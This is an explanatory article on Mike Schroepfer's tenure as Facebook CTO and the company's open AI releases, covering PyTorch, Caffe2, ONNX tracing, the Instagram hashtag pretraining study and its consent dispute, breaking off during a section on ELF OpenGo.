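# Mike Schroepfer and Facebook's Open-Source AI Tools, 2016 to 2021: ONNX, PyTorch 1.0 and the Case for Openness

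## Schroepfer's role at Facebook and what "open" can mean in AI

Mike Schroepfer was chief technology officer of Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) from 2013 to 2022. Artificial intelligence was among the areas he ran, and during his tenure Facebook gave away much of the AI software its engineers had written. The best-known example is PyTorch, a code library that researchers and companies around the world now use to build their own AI systems. Schroepfer publicly defended this sharing as good for science and good for Facebook. Judging his case requires knowing what Facebook released, because a company can publish a research paper or a finished AI model and call either one "open".

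### Career and laboratory

Schroepfer studied computer science at Stanford and in 2005 became vice president for engineering at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Facebook hired him in 2008 to run its engineering. His work in those years was mostly keeping the site up, which he told The New York Times was "like a bus rolling downhill on fire with four flat tires" (*Facebook’s A.I. Whiz Now Faces the Task of Cleaning It Up*, 2019). He became chief technology officer in 2013 and was asked to look for technologies the company should explore next. He reported to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and by the end of his tenure he oversaw virtual reality and blockchain as well as AI, according to Wagner (2021) in *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*.

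Facebook set up its AI laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), in Schroepfer's first year in the post. The company had long avoided research with no product attached, and Schroepfer told Kahn (2020), for *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, that setting up FAIR was "a big change for the company". Its first director was Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had developed the type of neural network that now recognises objects in photographs. LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that Facebook first rang him for advice, then put him in touch with Schroepfer. He turned the job down because he would not leave his university or his city, and suggested other people. After two conversations with Zuckerberg, the company agreed that he could stay at NYU and in New York. LeCun announced the laboratory on 9 December 2013, as Drobnis (2013) reported in *Facebook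 creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*. That month Schroepfer and Zuckerberg also interviewed researchers in a casino hotel suite at Lake Tahoe, where the field was holding its main conference, and Zuckerberg did most of the talking.

It seems fair to call Schroepfer one of FAIR's founders, although Meta (2023), in its history of the laboratory's first ten years, credited Zuckerberg and LeCun and left him out. He was present in both LeCun's account and the newspaper's. Soumith Chintala (2025), in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, thanked Zuckerberg and Schroepfer and wrote that neither FAIR nor PyTorch would have happened without them. Chintala had led PyTorch for almost eight years, so he was in a position to know, though people are often generous in farewell notes.

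Openness was part of the arrangement from the start, and LeCun wanted it at least partly to help hire scientists. He told Popular Science, in *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, that a laboratory hoping to attract the best people has to give them freedom and be very open about its research. He added that this suited "a philosophy of openness" already present at Facebook. Schroepfer built a separate group, Applied Machine Learning, to turn the laboratory's work into products. He told Kahn that he still judged FAIR by its effect on those products, but with more patience than he would show a product team.

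### The second-day keynotes

F8 was Facebook's conference for outside developers. From 2016 to 2019 Schroepfer opened its second day, which the company devoted to longer-range technology. The theme in 2016 was a ten-year roadmap covering connectivity, AI, and virtual and augmented reality. He explained to High (2016), in *Mike Schroepfer, Chief Technology Officer of Facebook*, how the three were connected. About four billion people had no internet access and needed it. People who had access faced more information than they had time for, and only AI could sort it at Facebook's scale. People who lived far from their friends wanted to feel that they were in the same room, and the headsets were meant to provide that feeling. He said that a lot of this came directly from Zuckerberg.

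After his introduction, other speakers gave the details. Facebook's *F8 Day Two Roundup* for 2016 covers wireless antennas, image search and social virtual reality. Its passage on open source is only about tools for making phone apps, not AI. The 2017 programme was similar. Facebook reported a wireless link of 36 gigabits per second over 13 kilometres, the head of Applied Machine Learning spoke about AI, and the chief scientist of Oculus Research spoke about augmented reality. But this time the open-source news was an AI framework called Caffe2, and Facebook's *F8 2017* (2017) includes the line "We believe AI belongs to everyone."

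That sentence comes from unsigned company text. Schroepfer may well have said something like it on stage, but Facebook's write-ups paraphrase his remarks in only a sentence or two, so it would be a mistake to attribute the slogan to him.

There are better sources for what he thought, though not many. He published a post on 13 January 2016, after speaking at a symposium at New York University, and SiliconANGLE reprinted it in full with his approval as *Facebook CTO in NYC shares his thoughts on the future* (2016). Five years later he signed an essay on PyTorch, *The community that’s changing the world of AI* (2021). An earlier signed text, *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2015), is mostly a list of results, but it already presents AI as a long-term effort alongside connectivity and virtual reality. There are also interviews and press reports of his talks. The press reports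 need some care, because a reporter's paraphrase can be broader than what the speaker said. Netimperative, for example, reported him as saying that Facebook openly published all its AI research. Even if he put it that strongly, "research" excludes much of Facebook's work on AI.

### Networks, weights and frameworks

A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. The calculation consists of small units, and a typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on if it is above zero:

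output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph. The w's are the weights, and b is another adjustable number that is usually counted as a weight too. Each layer of units feeds the next, and the last layer produces an output, such as a score for "dog". LeCun dislikes comparisons with the brain and prefers to speak of a black box with 500 million knobs, according to Popular Science. In this comparison, the weights are the positions of the knobs.

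Training sets a network's weights. In the most common form, software runs the network on an example with a known answer and measures the error. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more examples, often millions. This takes data and a lot of computing, usually on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once.

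Inference means using the network after training. The weights stay fixed, and a new photograph goes through the calculation once. This takes far less computation than training, so a phone can do it. In November 2016 Schroepfer showed a Lisbon audience Caffe2Go, a system that ran on the phone itself and redrew live video in the style of a painting. Earlier effects of this kind had required a round trip to a server, as Preimesberger (2016) explained in *Facebook CTO Explains AI's Role in Long-Term Roadmap*.

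Most people use a framework rather than write this from scratch. A framework is a library that supplies the standard operations, computes the corrections to the weights automatically and sends the heavy arithmetic to the GPUs. Fortune (2019) called frameworks a first attempt at making neural networks practical for ordinary developers, and named TensorFlow, which Google introduced in 2015, as the leading one. A researcher using a framework writes model code, often fairly short, that defines the layers and how they connect. The trained weights are stored in a separate file.

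### Six things a company can open

LeCun was more careful than the paraphrase of Schroepfer. He told Popular Science that his laboratory published "pretty much everything" and open-sourced "a lot of the code we write". Publishing papers and releasing code are different kinds of openness, and there are at least four others.

A paper lets an outsider see how a method works, check the reasoning and try to rebuild it. Rebuilding can be hard, as Facebook found with a method for training image networks. These networks spend most of their training time on convolutions, in which a small filter slides across a picture. Researchers at New York University showed in a 2014 paper that a mathematical conversion, the Fourier transform, could speed this up by replacing the sliding with point-by-point multiplication. Even with the paper, Facebook's engineers needed what the company described as considerable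 engineering effort to rebuild the method. The pictures and filters in these networks are so small that the time spent converting them back and forth can cancel the gain.

Publishing code saves other people work. Once Facebook released its convolution software, anyone could run, measure and change it. The company advertised a speed-up of up to 23.5 times over NVIDIA's equivalent, and users could check when it held because the code was public. Facebook's own figures showed that speed-up for large filters of 13 by 13 points, but a speed-up of at most 1.84 times for filters of 3 by 3.

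A framework lets outsiders build things its publisher never thought of, while research code mostly lets them repeat one method. Chintala remembers a graduate student at a conference in 2017 who had been stuck for three years and was ready to graduate within three months of starting to use PyTorch. The story suggests that sharing a framework can save other researchers time, though one student's experience proves little about frameworks in general.

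Open file formats are easy to undervalue. Each framework stores models in its own way, so a model from one will not normally run in another. A shared public format lets outsiders move a trained model between frameworks and lets chip makers support one format instead of several. ONNX, which Facebook released with Microsoft and Amazon, is such a format, but it does not give anyone access to models they don't already have.

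Someone who has a model's trained weights and code can run the finished system the same day, without needing the training data or paying to train it. They can also train it further with a few examples of their own to suit a new purpose. But they can't see what data the model learned from, or repeat the original training to check the published results.

With the training data, an outsider can train a rival model from scratch, compare two methods on equal terms, or look for wrong labels and private material. Facebook did publish data sets, including bAbI, a set of question-answering exercises that test whether software understands text. Photographs and posts that belong to a company's users are much harder to release than exercises researchers wrote for testing.

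Code is open source when its licence lets anyone, including competitors, use, change and redistribute it. "Open weights" means only that people can download a model's trained weights. The training code and data may not be included, and the licence often forbids some uses. A release can be both open source and open weights if its code and weights both carry a permissive licence, but neither term implies the other.

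The difference matters more for AI than for older software. Anyone with the source code of an ordinary program can rebuild it, but the complete source code of a neural network isn't enough, because nearly everything the network can do is stored in its weights. PyTorch is an open-source tool for making models. Llama 2, the language model that Meta released in 2023, has open weights under Meta's own licence, but Meta still presented its launch as part of "our open source strategy".

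### What Facebook had released by April 2017

Facebook released its convolution code on 16 January 2015, the day The Next Web published *Facebook open-sources its deep-learning AI tools* (2015). The code was a set of add-ons for Torch, a framework that university laboratories, Google and Twitter already used, so Facebook was improving a shared tool and not yet offering one of its own.

On 10 December 2015 Facebook unveiled its next release, Big Sur, a server for training neural networks that fits none of the six headings. It held eight GPUs and ran twice as fast as its predecessor. Facebook said it planned to submit the design to the Open Compute Project, through which companies share plans for data-centre hardware. Any firm could then have the machine built (Higginbotham, 2015, *Facebook Wants Everyone to Have Faster AI*), but it would still have to find the software, data and money.

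PyTorch followed on 19 January 2017, according to the PyTorch team's anniversary post a year later. Facebook described it as initially the work of a handful of FAIR researchers, who built it on top of Torch. Facebook released Caffe2, a framework for running models on servers and phones, on 18 April 2017, the first day of that year's F8. Amazon and Microsoft immediately added it to their cloud services, according to VentureBeat (2017). It also came with a "Model Zoo" of trained models, as reported in Mobile Europe's *Facebook makes damn fine Caffe2 open source to encourage in-app machine learning*. Facebook was therefore sharing weights well before the debate over Llama, though the models seem to have been included mainly to help developers try out the framework.

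Facebook now had two public frameworks of its own, PyTorch and Caffe2. Yangqing Jia, who led engineering for its AI platform, wrote in an online comment quoted by VentureBeat that PyTorch was for research and unusual experiments, while Caffe2 was for "industrial-strength applications", especially on phones. He promised ways to convert models between the two. Facebook needed these itself, because its researchers worked in one framework and its products ran on the other. Schroepfer later conceded that discoveries by Facebook's research teams used to take a long time to reach its apps.

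## ONNX and PyTorch 1.0: making AI models portable

Facebook used PyTorch for research and Caffe2 for products, and the two ran models differently. PyTorch ran them in immediate mode, line by line as ordinary Python code. Researchers, who may change a model many times a day, could stop anywhere, look at the numbers and try something else. Caffe2 ran models in graph mode, as a fixed graph of operations that software could optimize before running it. This suited products, which run much the same model every day on huge amounts of new data, so that small efficiency gains on each run add up.

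PyTorch's *The road to 1.0* (2018) gives examples of these improvements, such as fusing three consecutive steps of an image network into one, or doing the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory. At Facebook's scale, even a 10 per cent improvement in speed or memory use was a big win. But software can make these changes only if the whole calculation is available beforehand, and in immediate mode the next operation is unknown until the Python program reaches it.

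Someone therefore had to rebuild each successful research model before it could reach users. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (2017), in *Facebook and Microsoft introduce new open ecosystem for interchangeable AI frameworks*, described two common workarounds. Some organisations made their researchers work in the production system, and others translated models by hand. According to Facebook's *ONNX expansion speeds AI development*, rewriting models for another framework could slow development by weeks or months.

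### A model as a list of operations

Facebook and Microsoft announced ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, on 7 September 2017. Quiñonero Candela, who ran Facebook's Applied Machine Learning group, signed Facebook's post, but Microsoft's post explains the design better. An ONNX file describes a model as a list of nodes. Each node calls one operator, such as multiplication or addition, and has at least one input and one output. One node's output can be another's input, so the nodes form a graph, which cannot contain loops.

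A layer of the units described earlier needs only three nodes: one to multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results, one to add b, and one to replace negative totals with zero. The file normally also stores the weights.

Each framework that supports ONNX supplies its own code for the standard operators, such as multiplication, because an ONNX file doesn't contain that code. Caffe2 could therefore use its own fast routines to run a model from PyTorch. The format's weak point is that a framework can't run a model properly if it lacks one of the model's operators.

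A shared format reduces the work for chip makers. If engineers had to connect every framework to every type of chip separately, four frameworks and five chips would need 20 connections. A shared format cuts that to nine, with one exporter for each framework and one importer for each chip.

### How tracing works, and how it can go wrong

Caffe2 already stored its models as graphs, so adding ONNX support was fairly simple. PyTorch was harder because a PyTorch model is a program. Facebook's engineers wrote a tracer, which runs the program once on an example input and records its operations as a graph.

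Quiñonero Candela illustrated this with a short program, which amounts to:

```
x = 2y
if a condition holds:  z = x + y
otherwise:             z = x × y
```

Suppose y is 3, so that x is 6. If the condition holds, z is 6 + 3 = 9. If it doesn't, z is 6 × 3 = 18. Now suppose an engineer traces the program on an input for which the condition holds. The tracer records a doubling and an addition. It records neither the condition nor the multiplication, because the condition isn't one of the operations it tracks and the multiplication never ran. The exported model will therefore always add:

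| y | Correct z if the condition holds | Correct z if it doesn't | z from the exported model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 50 | 15 |

The exported model is wrong whenever the program should have multiplied, and it gives no warning because the file has no record of the second branch. A careless test could also miss the mistake, since both branches give the same answer at y = 1.5.

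Quiñonero Candela's defence was that in many models the condition always has the same result during inference. It often checks the size of the input, and an app that shrinks every photograph to one size always takes the same branch. For such a model the trace is correct and much simpler than the program.

Loops cause a similar problem. The tracer writes out a loop as many times as it ran, so if a model that reads word by word is traced on a five-word sentence, the result works only for five-word sentences. Tracing therefore suited image networks, which usually put every picture through the same layers, much better than it suited language models. Quiñonero Candela wrote that it worked for "many common neural networks" but not for programs whose path depends on the data.

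### Partners and the first production version

The hardware companies AMD, ARM, Huawei, IBM, Intel and Qualcomm announced their support within five weeks. In *ONNX AI Format Adds Partners*, Bill Jia (2017) wrote that ONNX appealed to them because improvements made for it would reach more developers. (He is not the Yangqing Jia who led engineering for Facebook's AI platform.) NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services had joined by December 2017, when Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft declared the first version ready for production. That version covered most image applications, and support for language models was still to come.

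Google was not among the partners, although its TensorFlow was the leading framework. The December announcement credited TensorFlow's converter to community contributors. Five months later, Facebook's *AI at F8 2018* (2018) listed TensorFlow among the tools that ONNX supported, next to Facebook's and Microsoft's own, without mentioning those contributors, so a reader could easily have taken Google for a partner.

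By May 2018, Baidu and three other companies had joined ONNX, and developers could convert ONNX models for use in iPhone apps. Facebook now wrote that ONNX worked with "the vast majority of model types". That seems generous, because in the same post Facebook listed language networks first among the remaining work and called them especially hard to move between frameworks. Facebook had used PyTorch, Caffe2 and ONNX together to deploy its translation system, so moving a language model was possible, but it probably took extra effort.

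### PyTorch 1.0

Facebook announced PyTorch 1.0 on 2 May 2018, the second day of F8. Schroepfer introduced it on stage, and Bill Jia signed the written announcement, *Announcing PyTorch 1.0 for both research and production* (2018). Jia wrote that moving a model from PyTorch to Caffe2 had once been slow, manual and error-prone. He said ONNX had made the process smoother, but using three tools still involved manual steps that were "complicated and time-consuming".

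He did not list them, but the PyTorch team's post of the same day suggests what they were. An engineer whose model contained loops or conditions would have had to rework it by hand, because the tracer could not capture those. Preparing a model for production also involved choosing how to arrange its data in memory, how precise its numbers should be and which chip-specific routines to use.

The plan for 1.0 was to let one framework work in both modes through a compiler called torch.jit, which included the tracer. Until then, traces had been useful mainly for export. Now PyTorch would run them itself, without Python, using fast code that drew on Caffe2.

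The more important addition was script mode. A developer marks a function with a short annotation, and the compiler translates the function's source code into a graph. Because the compiler doesn't rely on an example run, the graph keeps loops and both branches of a condition. A scripted version of the program above would correctly return 18 when y is 3 and the condition fails.

Script mode supported only part of the Python language, and compiled code is harder to debug. To limit the inconvenience, the PyTorch team made both tracing and scripting optional. A developer could trace most of a model and script only the part with a loop in it. If a scripted function didn't work properly, the developer could remove the annotation and debug it as ordinary Python. Researchers who didn't need to put models into production could ignore both tools. Bill Jia promised only that developers would share "the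 majority of code" between research and production.

The two frameworks were also to merge. Caffe2 (2018), the project's announcement of the merger, explained that the teams had combined their code repositories a month earlier and would next combine the packages that users install. Developers would write models in PyTorch's style, and Caffe2's engine would run them in data centres and on phones. Existing Caffe2 models would keep working. ONNX would be the common representation of models inside the merged framework and the format for exporting them. The Caffe2 team hoped for a production-ready release that summer.

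### What Schroepfer said, and the company's figures

The Register's *Hot stuff* has the fullest report of Schroepfer's remarks on the new version. It paraphrases him as telling the audience that the version combined PyTorch, Caffe2 and ONNX, and that developers would be able to use the tools they preferred and run their models at peak performance on whichever cloud service they chose. No statement about ONNX in Schroepfer's own words has turned up, and this paraphrase is the closest thing to one, so the published case for the format comes from Quiñonero Candela and Bill Jia.

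One sentence about PyTorch survives as a direct quotation in SiliconANGLE's *Toward better AI* (2018): "We've seen massive organic adoption of PyTorch." Bill Jia supported this with two figures. Users had downloaded PyTorch more than 1.1 million times in a little over a year, and over the previous month it was the second most cited deep-learning framework on arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers. The citations are better evidence than the downloads, which are weak evidence because one person may install the software on several machines and again with each update.

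Neither figure compares PyTorch with TensorFlow among developers in general. Synced (2018) reported in October that about 19,100 users had starred PyTorch on the code-sharing site GitHub, against 111,400 for TensorFlow and 13,700 for Amazon's MXNet. Stars are a crude measure of interest, but TensorFlow had almost six times as many as PyTorch, which suggests that Schroepfer's "massive" was fair for researchers but an exaggeration for other developers.

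The largest figures in the announcement were for Caffe2, which made more than 200 trillion predictions a day and ran on more than a billion phones. Facebook claimed at the same conference that its AI tools served 2 billion people, which works out to about 100,000 predictions per person per day. Bill Jia also credited "the technology in PyTorch 1.0" with 6 billion translations a day, in a system covering the 48 languages most used on Facebook. Version 1.0 did not exist yet, and the translations came from PyTorch, Caffe2 and ONNX used together.

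The figures show that Facebook relied heavily on the software it was giving away, which an outside developer choosing a framework would want to know. They are not evidence that PyTorch 1.0 worked, however. Facebook presented the tools alongside new research, including an image-recognition model trained on hashtagged photographs.

### Release and the end of Caffe2

PyTorch 1.0 was not released over the summer, but a preview came out in October 2018 at the first PyTorch Developer Conference. According to Facebook, Google added PyTorch 1.0 to its cloud service, and engineers from both companies were working to make the framework run on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. The stable version followed in December. It included a way for researchers to publish trained models that others could load directly, according to DevClass' *PyTorch team sips Caffe2, serves up production ready machine learning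 library*.

Translation was an early test of whether one framework could serve both research and production. Spisak (2019) reports in *PyTorch Adds New Dev Tools as it Hits Production Scale* that by May 2019 Facebook was building and running its translation service entirely on PyTorch 1.0. The service made nearly 6 billion translations a day, about as many as the year before, but researchers and product engineers now shared a single code base. This is better evidence for the new design than anything in the 2018 announcement, though it is still the company's own account.

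The rest of Facebook took longer. In June 2021 the company announced that it was moving all its AI systems to PyTorch and away from Caffe2, work that had begun more than a year earlier (Facebook, 2021). Over 1,700 PyTorch models were in full production, and 93 per cent of new training models, which identify and analyse content, used PyTorch. Engineers had to check each model's speed and accuracy in both frameworks, which could take up to a few weeks. Three years after the merger announcement, moving a model between Facebook's own two frameworks could still take about as long as the rewriting that ONNX was meant to avoid.

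Facebook reported gains for some teams that had finished the move. Models that pick out people in live video, so that phones can add visual effects, ran 14 per cent faster and loaded 24 per cent faster. Deploying one took minutes instead of up to three days. Caffe2's website carries a notice that the project is retiring its programming interfaces.

### PyTorch under a foundation

Meta gave up formal control of PyTorch on 12 September 2022. The new owner was the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation*, 2022). The PyTorch Foundation's governing board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The board took over business decisions, while individual maintainers kept control of technical ones (PyTorch, 2022). This left Meta's engineers with a great deal of influence, and Chintala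 was still leading PyTorch from inside Meta three years later.

PyTorch is now the dominant framework, though it's hard to say by how much. When Soumith Chintala left in November 2025, he put it at "90%+ adoption in AI", without explaining what he had counted. An article reposted on Longterm Wiki gives lower figures, 63 per cent of training models and 70 per cent of research implementations, and links the first to PyTorch's own review of 2024. These figures measure different things and all seem to come from people close to the project, so none of them is strong evidence.

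Competitors' behaviour is more convincing. Google and Amazon both backed rival frameworks in 2018, but at the PyTorch conference in October 2026 both had software that lets PyTorch run directly on their own AI chips. PyTorch (2026) described Google's software as a joint project with Meta. Developers can sometimes move existing work to a Google chip by changing only the device name, although getting the best speed may take more changes.

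The foundation has also grown beyond one framework, hosting six projects by December 2026, according to Simpson (2026) in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*. PyTorch made three releases in the third quarter, ending with version 2.15. Its contributors also closed more than 3,000 issues in one month while clearing old problems with TorchScript, the system that grew out of the 2018 script mode.

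### ONNX today

ONNX also moved to the Linux Foundation, under a group called LF AI, and is still in active development. *ONNX v1.21.0 Released* (Fehlner, 2026) announced new operators and support for two-bit numbers, which help shrink large models. Microsoft has used the format heavily. In 2019 it was already building language models in PyTorch and running them in its products with ONNX Runtime, its program for running ONNX files.

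ONNX has stayed narrower than its founders hoped. In 2018 Facebook described plans to extend it from inference to training, but the ONNX project page still lists inference as its focus. Large language models often run on other software. Mark Collier, the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, called one such program, vLLM, "the inference engine of choice for the industry" in a post for PyTorch, though he is not a neutral source because his foundation hosts vLLM.

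PyTorch has since replaced the TorchScript-based exporter as its default. PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025) explains that the new exporter still follows an example input and removes most of the program's branches and loops. The new exporter also records the conditions an input's dimensions must meet for the graph to be valid, which addresses one common cause of the silent error in the 2017 example. The exported model still accepts only inputs of the same size as the example unless the developer specifies otherwise, and loops still need special treatment.

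Support for the standard operators is also uneven. Microsoft wrote in 2017 that every framework supporting ONNX would implement them. In May 2026, ONNX's *Backend Scoreboard*, which publishes the results of automatic tests, showed that ONNX Runtime supported 187 of 201 operators and scored 85 per cent. Another program, tract, supported 109 and scored 33 per cent. A developer who exports a model still has to check that the software receiving it can run it.

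## The Instagram hashtag model and the Go program: what was released and what was kept

Schroepfer presented the hashtag model at F8 in May 2018 as a way round a shortage of labelled photos. Statt quotes the talk in *Facebook is using billions of Instagram images to train artificial intelligence algorithms*: "We rely almost entirely on hand-curated, human-labeled data sets." Schroepfer added that even the most advanced system could not identify something nobody had taken the time to label.

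Facebook wrote in its engineering post that it trained some models on as many as 50 million images, and that people could not label billions by hand. Instagram's users, however, had already attached hashtags to billions of photos, which gave Facebook free but unreliable labels. Manohar Paluri, who led computer vision in Applied Machine Learning, said in Popular Science's *Facebook used billions of hashtagged Instagram photos to train its AI* that people tag photos taken near the Eiffel Tower with its name even if the tower isn't in them, and post birthday cakes without the tag #cake. Using such labels for a first round of training is called weakly supervised pretraining.

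### From hashtags to labels

At the time, researchers usually pretrained an image network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photos that people had sorted into 1,000 classes, and then tuned it for a particular task. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) instead pretrained on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram photos.

The researchers first drew up lists of hashtags using WordNet, a database of English that groups words by shared meaning. One list had about 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and another had about 17,000 that covered nouns in general. They then sampled public photos with at least one listed hashtag in the caption and ignored any other hashtags. They merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos into one label, but only if both had exactly the same set of meanings in WordNet.

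Some hashtags are far more common than others. The most frequent on the long list, #fineart, appeared more than a million times as often as the rarest, #shirtfront. To stop the common ones from dominating, the researchers repeated photos with rare hashtags:

repeats = max(1, √(t/f))

Here f is the hashtag's frequency and t is a threshold. If a hashtag is 100 times rarer than the threshold, its photos appear ten times. This kind of balancing raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 6 per cent.

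The network was a 101-layer ResNeXt, a type of convolutional network, and it assigned each hashtag a probability. For a photo with two hashtags, the target was one half for each. Training ran on 336 GPUs in 42 machines. A mid-sized version with 193 million weights took about 22 days to train on all 3.5 billion photos, which would have taken one of those machines two and a half years. The 22 days cover only that version, although Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Used 3.5 Billion Instagram Photos to Improve Its Artificial Intelligence*, gave the figure for the entire project.

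In the last step, the researchers used human labels again. They replaced the layer that predicted hashtags with one that had an output for each ImageNet class, then trained the whole network on ImageNet's photos for 30 more passes. The mid-sized version scored 84.2 per cent this way and 83.6 per cent when they trained only the new final layer and froze the rest, so it had learned most of the features it used from the hashtags.

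Some of ImageNet's test pictures were bound to be among the billions of training photos. Facebook's engineering post mentions a method for removing duplicates, but Mahajan and colleagues describe only finding and counting them. Software searched for near matches, and people checked the closest ones by eye. The researchers found copies of 150 of the 50,000 test photos, or 0.3 per cent, and included these in the reported scores. Marking all 150 as wrong lowers the mid-sized network's score only slightly, from 84.2 to 83.9 per cent.

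### What the experiment found

The scores below are the share of ImageNet test photos for which the network's first answer was right.

| Weights in the network | Instagram photos | Hashtags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 193 million | none | none | 79.6% |
| 193 million | 940 million | 1,500 | 84.2% |
| 193 million | 3.5 billion | 17,000 | 84.2% |
| 466 million | 940 million | 1,500 | 85.1% |
| 829 million | 940 million | 1,500 | 85.4% |

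More photos improved accuracy, but at a falling rate. Each tenfold increase raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, so going from 100 million photos to a billion gained about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. Beyond a billion, this pattern weakened. Larger networks gained more from the extra photos, and Mahajan and colleagues concluded that their networks were too small for the data.

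The choice of hashtags mattered about as much as the number of photos. On the standard test, training on 940 million photos with hashtags matched to its classes worked as well as training on 3.5 billion with the long list. On a harder test with 9,000 classes, the long list scored about 7 points higher. Some of the record score therefore came from choosing hashtags to suit the test. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), a later Facebook paper, supports this reading. With the pretrained network frozen, a hashtag model scored 81.6 per cent on ImageNet, while a model trained on random, unlabelled photos scored about 65 per cent. After full tuning, the two models' scores were close.

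Wrong labels reduced accuracy surprisingly little: by less than 1 per cent when 10 per cent of the hashtags were replaced with random ones, and by about 2 per cent when 25 per cent were replaced. This is good evidence that scale can compensate for random mistakes, but weaker evidence about mistakes that many users share, such as tagging a landmark that is out of view, because those don't cancel out in the same way.

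Hashtags record what is in a photo but not where. Pretraining on them made the network worse at locating points on the human body. It scored 65.3 per cent, compared with 67.0 per cent after ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

The 85.4 per cent that Facebook advertised is in the last row of the table, for the largest network trained on just under a billion photos. Facebook's *F8 2018* (2018) gives the 3.5 billion photos and the record score in neighbouring sentences without mentioning the smaller set, so it is easy to link the score to the wrong set. According to Motamedi Ward (2018), in *Day 2 of F8 2018*, Srinivas Narayanan, the director of Applied Machine Learning, did explain the difference on stage. Schroepfer claimed that the results were "1 to 2 percent better than any other system", which was modest if anything, since the best earlier score in the paper's comparison is 82.7 per cent. Others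 have since passed the 2018 record, and Google's CoCa model reached 91.0 per cent in 2022.

### Paper, code, weights and photos

The paper came out with the announcement in May 2018 and is detailed enough for a well-equipped laboratory to follow the method. The weights came out a year later. Facebook had promised at F8 to open-source the models' "embeddings", the lists of numbers that a network computes to describe a picture. It eventually published something more useful, the full weights of four networks, including the one that set the record. Ecosyste.ms' *Weakly Supervised Learning On Images* dates the project's GitHub page to 11 June 2019, and Synced's *Facebook Model Pretrained on Billions of Instagram Hashtags Achieves SOTA Results* (2019) reported the release on 26 June.

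According to Facebook's *WSL Images*, Facebook trained all four networks on the 940 million photos with 1,500 hashtags, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet before release. It did not release the network trained on 3.5 billion photos with a longer list of hashtags, although the longer list had worked better for more varied tasks in the paper's tests. The CC BY-NC 4.0 licence lets people share and adapt the weights but forbids commercial use, so the models have open weights but are not open source.

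The code Facebook released, *hubconf.py*, is a 78-line script that assembles a network and downloads its weights. It doesn't include code for collecting photos, merging hashtags or training the network.

Outsiders who had ImageNet's test photos could still use the weights to check the 85.4 per cent accuracy figure. They could also study questions the original paper had not examined. About five weeks after the release, *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reported that the models handled corrupted images better than any earlier model.

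Nobody outside Facebook could repeat the training, because they could not know which photos had been used or download them in bulk. Mahajan and colleagues admitted that "it is not possible for others to replicate our results at this time", but thought it better to publish on those terms than not at all. They also argued that their data was more open than JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, since anyone could browse Instagram by hashtag and see what the pictures looked like. People could do that, but it did not give them a copy of the training data. An outsider with enough GPUs could have tested the method on other photos, but this would not have confirmed Facebook's own result.

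Facebook itself used the work commercially. Vanian reported that Schroepfer told the F8 audience the improvements were already in various products, and Paluri said the new system was helping to flag objectionable photos. LeCun confirmed in Fortune's *Facebook says its new A.I. that learns without labelled data* (2021) that a system trained on Instagram hashtags was grouping users' photos by theme.

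### The dispute over consent

Some reporters objected at once that Instagram's users had never knowingly agreed to this. Statt wrote that people might not know the company was mining their public posts to build AI. Futurism's *So, Yeah* complained that Facebook had taken billions of images "with no warning". Facebook was already in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users without their consent.

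The company answered that the photos were public. It called them "publicly available" in its announcements, and Mahajan and colleagues listed public visibility as one of the data's "nice properties". TechRadar's *Facebook is using your Instagram hashtags to teach its AI image recognition* (2018) added that nothing came from private accounts and that the system recognised objects, not faces. The remarks reporters quoted from Schroepfer don't address consent.

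This is a better answer to a charge of snooping than to the charge people made. Someone who posts a picture of pancakes with a hashtag wants strangers to find it, but has not agreed to label training data for the company. In its engineering post, Facebook argued that it was using hashtags "as they were always intended", to make images more accessible, which is an exaggeration. But the practice was not new, since other researchers had already trained networks on 100 million Flickr photos and the comments on them. Training a network to recognize brown bears also probably does little harm to the people who photographed them.

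Meta kept to the same rule as it used the photos in more ways. Its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told Australian legislators that its AI systems learned partly from public posts, which on Facebook went back to 2007, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI-training data*. European privacy law let users there opt out. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into a made-up picture. Critics again asked why the company had not sought permission first, as Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported, and this time Meta could not reply that the system dealt only with objects.

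### ELF OpenGo

On the day Schroepfer announced the hashtag results, Facebook also released a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo in 2016, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. DeepMind published papers on both, but Facebook complained in an unsigned write-up of F8 that the AlphaGo model "remains a closely held secret". Yuandong Tian, who led Facebook's Go project, wrote on a slide in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*: "Impressive Results, No code, No model".

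AlphaGo Zero's method is simple to state. A network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a prediction v of the result and a probability p for each possible move. A search then tries out promising moves and spends more of its effort on the better ones, which yields an improved set of probabilities, π. The program plays itself this way millions of times, and training reduces the error

(v − z)² − Σ π log p

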